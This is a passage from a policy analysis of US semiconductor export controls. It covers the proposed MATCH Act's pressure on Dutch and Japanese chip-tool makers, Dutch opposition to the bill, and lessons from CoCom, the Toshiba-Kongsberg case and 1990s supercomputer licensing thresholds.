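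The main country-wide ban that survived covers immersion lithography, where ASML and Japan's Nikon compete but no American company does. A Dutch minister could easily conclude that lawmakers had protected American products and sacrificed foreign ones. The choice also has a technical reason. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, while Tom's Hardware notes that China has no equivalent immersion machine for volume production. Either lobbying or a strategy of targeting chokepoints could have produced this list, so the list alone can't show which one did.

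The version Baumgartner offered for the House defence bill in June, published by the House Rules Committee, was milder still. American officials would consult allies when choosing machines and factories, and Commerce could extend the deadline without the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy secretaries. Officials could also send their certificates to Congress confidentially.

### The Dutch campaign

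Dutch ministers have tried to stop the bill altogether. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress on 23 June. In a Bloomberg interview carried by The Straits Times, he said it was "exceptional" for him to take concerns to Congress. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that this was the second visit by Dutch ministers in a short time and that Sjoerdsma planned more meetings.

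The campaign became more vocal as the defence bill neared completion. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the government was focused on preventing the act's passage. The next day Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. He also complained that Washington was letting advanced AI chips go to China while tightening limits on allies, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an investors' article. He had previously left that comparison mostly to others.

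The Dutch parliament and then the cabinet wrote to Congress about the bill. According to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill unnecessary given existing rules and would not say whether his government might use American chipmakers' need for ASML's machines as leverage.

The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told the US Trade Representative that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The French trade minister said all EU instruments remained available but that Paris would not act impulsively. Both statements appear in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting the West as divided, though the article cites Reuters and Bloomberg for much of its account.

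On 4 December the Dutch government rejected the concession on servicing, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Even if Washington licensed every repair, the concession would protect only servicing and upgrades, which made up about 15 per cent of ASML's Chinese revenue in 2025. It also would not resolve the objection in principle, since American officials would still decide what Dutch engineers may do.

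If the bill passes, the Dutch government will look for ways to oppose its application, most directly by asking the Trump administration not to enforce it. The House text leaves room for that, since US officials could find that Dutch licensing has "the same practical effect" as American controls, draw up a short list of covered factories, or grant licences freely. The act would adopt the export-control law's exemption from ordinary judicial review, so a member of Congress or a competitor who objected would have trouble forcing officials to do more. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce the servicing rules only as far as it must.

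### Japan's position

Japan seems not to have campaigned publicly in a comparable way, so its position is easier to infer from its interests than from its statements. It gained from the rewrite, because the country-wide control on cryogenic etching would have hit Tokyo Electron. But the bill still covers Nikon's immersion machines, and Tokyo Electron would lose sales and unrestricted servicing at factories where it has kept working after its American competitors had to leave.

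Japan would struggle to meet the deadline even if it wanted to. Like the Dutch government, it has little legal power to control services or sales to named buyers, and eight months is a short time to draft and pass a law granting that power. The act accepts other controls with the same practical effect, so Japan could perhaps satisfy the United States by refusing export licences for spare parts and informally pressing Tokyo Electron. That would suit a government that wants to avoid passing a law against China.

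### Does a deadline with a threat bring more alignment?

Supporters of the bill can point to the limits of persuasion. ChinaTalk reports that Washington raised tool servicing with the Dutch and Japanese governments in 2024, and that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still maintaining tools in advanced Chinese factories two years later. By contrast, when the US claimed authority over two older ASML machines in 2023, this soon led to a matching Dutch control. A government that wants to keep its own licensing power has a reason to match American rules if it would otherwise lose that power, and the MATCH Act promises to return control to any ally that matches them.

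Writing the threat into law should also make it more believable. The Netherlands and Japan had little reason to fear that BIS would withdraw their exemptions from the December 2024 rule, but a president who must act by a set date cannot easily drop the threat in a trade deal. Sponsors also expect allies to benefit. John Moolenaar says the act would keep the next decade of chip manufacturing growth in the United States and allied countries, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. Factories built there would also buy Dutch and Japanese tools.

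The Dutch response so far gives the theory little support. The Dutch government has faced the bill since April, and Sjoerdsma said in December that its position had not changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ally's best move is to fight a bill that can still fail, and conceding early would weaken its opposition. Once the bill is law, the Dutch would be choosing between their own controls and American ones, and might change their position.

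The precedent from 2023 is also weaker than supporters suggest, because ASML lost almost nothing when the Dutch took over that licensing. The MATCH Act calls for a near-ban on a product line that brings in billions of euros. It would also keep China from expanding its output of ordinary chips, which European carmakers buy in large numbers. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, the Hindustan Times notes, and would need new DUV machines to make more.

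The prospect of Chinese retaliation could make allies more or less willing to adopt the controls themselves. IO+ reported in October that observers expected Beijing to restrict raw materials further. But Sjoerdsma, after his own talks with the Chinese, saw no sign of retaliation against the Netherlands, because Beijing regards the act as an American matter. If he is right, the Dutch have a reason to let the deadline pass, since China would have less cause to punish them for a control that Washington imposes over their protests than for one they adopt themselves. ASML might still suffer under China's new decrees, but the Dutch government could truthfully say it had resisted.

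That would give Washington control over the exports without its allies' cooperation. American officials have no inspectors in Dutch ports or ASML's factories, so they would depend on the company's compliance, its need for American parts and whatever help Dutch customs chose to give. ASML would probably obey, as it did in 2023. The damage would more likely appear in the next negotiation, over a future tool with little or no American technology.

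The deadline also lets Chinese buyers know how long they have to stock up. If ASML kept selling to them at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, it would sell them about €5 billion more machines in 240 days, including some that the act does not cover. CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. If that is right, a ban on new sales starting in late 2027 would hardly slow those two companies before 2030, and the act expires at the end of 2031. Any quick effect would have to come from restricting servicing.

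### How long unserviced machines would last

Experts disagree about how soon China's machines would fail without foreign help. Some told ChinaTalk that every affected tool would be unusable within a year. IO+ estimates that factories' yields, the share of chips that work, would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Others think Chinese engineers would keep most of the machines running.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of failure. According to industry estimates in the Hindustan Times, only about 40 per cent of the AI processors SMIC makes on DUV machines work, compared with a usual 80 per cent. If poor maintenance cut that share to 30 per cent, SMIC would lose a quarter of its output of working AI processors even with every machine still running. A machine that can no longer align the repeated exposures needed for AI chips may still make car chips for years.

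The larger disagreement is over which is scarce, skill or parts. ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff in Chinese factories to recalibrate machines and replace worn components, and a factory cannot run for long without that work. But both companies hire many of these engineers in China, and some work for Chinese subcontractors. ChinaTalk argues that if the foreign companies withdrew, the same people could stay on at higher pay. The specialists ASML sends from abroad for some jobs would be harder to replace.

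Parts are a more serious problem. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and they come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk could not establish whether these companies would have to stop deliveries, and expects that to depend on how strictly governments apply the rules. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply substitutes, and an unofficial trade in copied parts already exists. A factory with ten machines could also strip two to repair the other eight, which works for parts that fail occasionally but not for those that wear out in every machine.

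American toolmakers mostly had to leave China's advanced chip factories after October 2022. Four years later those factories are still running, and SMIC is making more AI chips than before. This is the best available test of the prediction that everything would stop within a year, and the result counts heavily against it. The comparison is imperfect because BIS licensed some supplies to SMIC, Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed, and Chinese companies can replace etching tools more easily than lithography machines. A cutoff of lithography servicing would probably do more harm than the American withdrawal did, but more through a gradual loss of output than a collapse.

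If ASML withdrew, China could also learn more about how its machines work. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the Hindustan Times that abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Chinese factories can already dismantle machines they own, but while ASML maintains them, a factory that did so would risk losing both ASML's service and a valuable production tool. A servicing ban would remove that deterrent. Licences would preserve it if Washington granted enough of them, which is one reason a supporter of strict controls might prefer the December version.

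### Events that would decide between the views

If Trump signs the defence bill on 20 December 2026 and it keeps the House timetable, officials would list the machines and factories by 20 March 2027 and report to Congress on the talks in April. The deadline for allies would fall on 17 August, or 16 October with the extension.

If the Dutch or Japanese government adopted a rule on servicing before August, that would be strong evidence that the threat worked, since neither did so in the years when the US relied on persuasion. The rule's contents would matter more than its existence, because the Dutch could match the law on paper by requiring licences and still approve nearly all of them. Chinese customs data would help show whether the Dutch were really applying a presumption of denial, since imports of Dutch immersion machines should then fall close to zero.

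If the allies change nothing and Washington certifies them anyway, the Dutch request for leniency will have worked and the threat will have been empty. The clause on confidential certificates, if it is in the final text, could hide this for some time. Letters from BIS to the heads of ASML and Tokyo Electron would be the clearest sign that Washington had gone ahead without allies, because the House text requires such letters when the controls take effect. What the two companies did next, and whether Beijing punished them or their governments, would show how much harm carrying out the threat had caused.

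The dispute over repairs would take longer to settle. If American licensing began in August 2027 and officials refused most applications, analysts could check the 12-to-18-month estimate against Huawei's Ascend chip deliveries and SMIC's yields between August 2028 and February 2029. If they granted most applications, nobody would learn how well China can maintain the machines alone.

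## What Cold War and 1990s controls show about coordination

The United States tried for more than four decades to keep technology from the Soviet Union, using persuasion, threats and its own example to influence many of the governments it is pressing today. Those decades provide more evidence about coordination than the three rounds of bargaining with the Netherlands and Japan since 2018. In the 1990s Washington also used a licensing threshold based on computing power, the closest earlier equivalent of the AI chip limits, and the computer industry lobbied to raise it.

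### How CoCom worked

From 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) met in Paris to agree on what companies in its member countries could not sell to the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and, from 1989, Australia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) explains that CoCom never had a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the bloc.

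CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Each government enforced the lists through its own licences. Every member had to consent to adding an item, and to any exception that let a company sell a sensitive listed item to a Soviet buyer.

Because decisions had to be unanimous, France alone could stop Washington from adding a type of computer to the control list. The list was therefore shorter than Washington wanted, covering only what the most reluctant member would accept. But the same rule let Washington veto foreign companies' sales of listed goods, such as a French company's sale of a listed computer to Moscow.

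A CoCom member could ask for an exception if an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach military users. Exceptions grew to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s, and the United States was partly responsible. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some ignored the rules altogether. The United States could veto its allies' requests, but the veto gave it less leverage when it wanted exceptions of its own.

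### Why the Americans wanted a longer list

American officials generally favoured broader and deeper restrictions than their allies did (Mastanduno 1990, *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*). In tense periods, such as the Korean War and the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy because it supported the military. In a 1976 report, the Pentagon argued that even ordinary commercial computers should be controlled because their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology, an argument that applies to almost any computer.

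European governments preferred to restrict only goods with a direct military use. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, but it was very important to some companies, and several governments hoped it would improve relations with Moscow.

American aid helped hold CoCom together at first. The United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in economic and military aid in 1949, and a 1951 law threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The allies still won large cuts to the list of controlled industrial goods in 1954 and 1958. Washington mostly accepted a shorter list and pressed for better enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s.

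That history partly contradicts their wider argument that narrow controls tend to grow. The controls grew in the 1980s, when the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. But members had shortened the list in the 1950s and did so again after communist governments fell in Eastern Europe. The length of the list seems to have depended on how threatened the members felt and how much they needed the United States.

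### When allies followed the United States

*Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's history of CoCom up to 1990, finds that allies cooperated best when Washington limited controls to goods of clear military importance and held American companies to the same rules. They resisted when Washington tried to wage a broader economic war.

Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, four of them in detail. Martin argues that partners join when they believe the leading state will not back out. They are more likely to believe this when the sanctions impose heavy costs on that state, or when it has made its commitment through an international institution, where breaking a promise would damage its reputation. Martin also finds that joint sanctions often begin with one state threatening or rewarding the others, so an ally's participation does not prove that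 it was willing.

Mastanduno and Martin both draw on the controls against the Soviet Union, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied separate cases. Gaining allies' cooperation is also different from achieving a sanction's aim. Repeated statistical tests have found no positive link between cooperation and success, perhaps because governments seek partners mainly in the hardest cases.

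Both accounts fit the pipeline crisis of 1982. Western European governments were helping to build a pipeline that would bring them Soviet gas. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration barred American companies from supplying the project. The following June, it extended the ban to foreign companies that used American technology. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British also resented that American farmers were still selling wheat to the Soviet Union, much as Dutch ministers now resent Nvidia's sales to China.

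European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and France ordered the French subsidiary of an American company, Dresser, to ship its compressors. Reagan lifted the ban in November. Antony Blinken, who wrote a book about the crisis before he became secretary of state, concluded that it had left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected". Washington had asked its allies to restrict trade that the CoCom list did not cover, had spared its own farmers, and had claimed authority over companies whose governments were ready to defend them.

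### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best example of an American threat that worked came five years later. In October 1980 the KGB told an executive of a Tokyo trading company that it wanted a machine for making large ships' propellers. The trading company put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests before, but it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment, according to Lind and Mastanduno. The French government later defended the sales, arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

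Toshiba Machine supplied milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them. Both sales broke CoCom's rules. The shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company involved, exposed the deal, and it became a public scandal in 1987. How much the machines helped is disputed, because Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived.

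In June 1987 the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba. The company's chairman and president resigned the next day. Within months Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff, while Norway passed a new export-control law. By the time Congress imposed sanctions in August 1988, American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts had lobbied against a broad ban. The final law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and kept their parent companies out of US government contracts.

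Japan and Norway therefore tightened enforcement while the punishment was still a threat. This supports the theory behind the MATCH Act and weakens the objection that allies will always wait to see whether a bill passes. But Washington was asking both governments to enforce a rule they had already accepted and their companies had broken, and neither could easily defend selling machines for making propellers to the Soviet navy. The MATCH Act would punish the Dutch for not adopting limits they have never accepted. A closer modern equivalent would be proof that ASML had shipped an EUV machine to China.

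### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement binds less

CoCom dissolved in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Without a common enemy, European governments no longer wanted to give Washington a veto over their exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, now has 42 members, including Russia and other former CoCom targets, and names no country as a target.

Members still agree unanimously on a list of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. For some goods, a member must tell the others if it approves a sale that another member has refused, but the sale can still go ahead. The "no undercut" rule that the American chip industry wants would prohibit such sales.

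Washington needed a year of diplomacy to stop ASML's first EUV sale to China. Under CoCom's rules, which no longer apply, it could have stopped the sale with a single objection.

Russia can also block additions to the list, and Lind and Mastanduno report that it gathers intelligence from the information members share. CoCom's members argued over what to add, but they shared an adversary.

### Limits on computing power in the 1990s

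In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers of supercomputers, began to coordinate their exports under an arrangement called the "Supercomputer Regime". American rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, the measure used for AI chips today, MTOPS was a calculated maximum rather than a machine's speed on a real task. The table shows the MTOPS level above which a company needed a licence to sell to countries such as China and Russia. The first two rows show general thresholds because the United States did not sort countries into four risk groups until 1996.

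| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 974-fold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. Single processors improved more slowly, but manufacturers were also putting more of them into each machine. A desktop computer with a 1998 Intel processor scored about 408, so the 1996 limit for military buyers equalled about five such desktops, and the 2002 limit equalled about 465 of them.

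The industry argued that Chinese buyers could get equally good machines elsewhere, an argument known as foreign availability. The 1996 increase relied heavily on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. The study predicted that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be so widespread by 1997 that nobody could control them.

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, examined the decision in *Export Controls* (1998) and found that the study had no data to support this conclusion. The study, which was mostly about American machines, assumed that manufacturers would lose track of where their older computers had gone after two years of open sales. The industry could therefore use its own exports as a reason to allow more.

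The United States loosened its rules even though coordination had largely worked. GAO found few foreign suppliers. Two of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide reported no sales to the group of countries that included China and Russia. A German company had made several sales to that group, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had controls similar to the American ones. China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of weaker machines.

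Washington granted 395 licences in 1995 and 42 in 1997, and by September 1997 American companies had shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to illegal exports after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the 1998 defence bill by requiring exporters to give the government ten days' notice of sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China. It also required the president to justify each new threshold in a report covering foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security.

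### The letter behind the 2002 threshold

In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. In December the president's report to Congress named ten companies that would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors. Each of these servers came close to 190,000 MTOPS. The limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS the following month.

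GAO's auditors then contacted all ten companies. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one, Unisys, was making such a server, and its director of government affairs co-chaired the industry coalition. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

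The lost sales would also have been small. In 2001, companies applied for 16 licences for machines at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved 15, including six for China. Japan sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. Defense officials told the auditors that the new limit was determined by the market and by what the administration thought it could control. Computers below the new limit could do 98 per cent of the Pentagon's computing work.

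This is better evidence of lobbying than anything made public so far about AI chips. Officials confirmed that the letter had prompted the change, and the president's report repeated an industry forecast that turned out to be wrong. Commerce replied that the letter was not the only reason, because most Wassenaar members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. The State Department accepted some of the criticism but thought the limits had become unenforceable, since buyers could link many small computers into a large one.

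GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had made the same point about linked computers. Engineers were using ordinary parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. An Indian organisation on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. But clusters were harder to run, and a Pentagon study in 2001 found that they did not match a purpose-built machine. The industry was right about the technology's direction, but it got a higher limit before its main claim had come true.

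The United States raised the limit alone while the Wassenaar threshold was 28,000, and other members complained that this gave American exporters an advantage. Most of these governments also wanted weaker controls, so they objected more to how Washington had acted than to the result. In this case, the need for unanimous agreement slowed the loosening of a control, just as it had slowed the tightening of controls under CoCom.

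The reports that Congress required did little to restrain the president. GAO found that the July 1999 report did not fully meet the law's requirements and made similar criticisms of the later ones, but the limits kept rising. The AI OVERWATCH Act may have the same weakness, because it also relies on officials to justify their decisions to Congress. Another defect of the 1998 law was that it wrote MTOPS into the statute. Commerce then cited the law as a reason to keep using the measure, which experts called outdated by 2000. According to GAO, the government did not replace it until 2006.

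### What carries over to AI chips

Today's chip controls depend on even fewer suppliers than the computer limits of the 1990s did. CoCom also had to make side deals with neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, whereas Washington now mainly needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. But the 1996 decision shows that having few suppliers makes a strict policy possible without ensuring that Washington will choose one.

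The clustering argument applies only partly to AI chips. Chinese developers can link weaker chips together, and Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert's estimate that it could take 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. But in the 1990s, the parts for a cluster came from ordinary personal computers, which no government could track. A handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and one foundry makes most of them. The remote-access rule also counts the chips in linked data centres together, while the old rules rated each machine separately.

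Unlike the MTOPS limit, the main limit for AI chips has not risen as the technology improved, and companies have gained more from changes in licence policy. In 2002, GAO asked each supplier what it could deliver and when, and the companies' claims about Huawei still deserve the same check.

China's economic weight is the biggest difference from the Cold War. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out that the Soviet and Chinese economies were largely isolated from the West by choice at the time, which made controls easier to manage. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can withhold minerals their factories need. A European government in 1960 could accept a short list of banned goods with little economic loss, but the Dutch and Japanese governments now risk much more. The narrow bargain that worked in the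 1960s would therefore be harder to repeat, even if Washington offered it.

Incentives might make up some of the difference. In the 1980s, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* proposed common controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, with much freer technology trade among the countries that adopted them. Washington already does a little of this by letting trusted countries buy AI chips without a licence. But the Netherlands and Japan mostly have that access now, so Washington would need to offer them something else in return for stricter rules on chipmaking machines.

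The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) rests on a legal claim much like the one Reagan gave up after five months. It gives Washington more power than it had in 1982 because the companies it targets are more dependent on America. European companies could finish the pipeline without much further American help, but ASML and Tokyo Electron need American parts and customers every year. They can reduce that dependence. After Congress put commercial satellites under weapons-export rules in the late 1990s, foreign manufacturers began designing satellites without American parts. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005, though the rules were probably not the only cause.

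Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, proposed a successor to CoCom in 2022. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between the United States and China. The 1984 arrangement with Japan suggests a smaller alternative, in which two or three governments coordinate their exports of one kind of machine. If the members also adopted CoCom's veto, the United States would have to let the Netherlands and Japan block American sales to China too.
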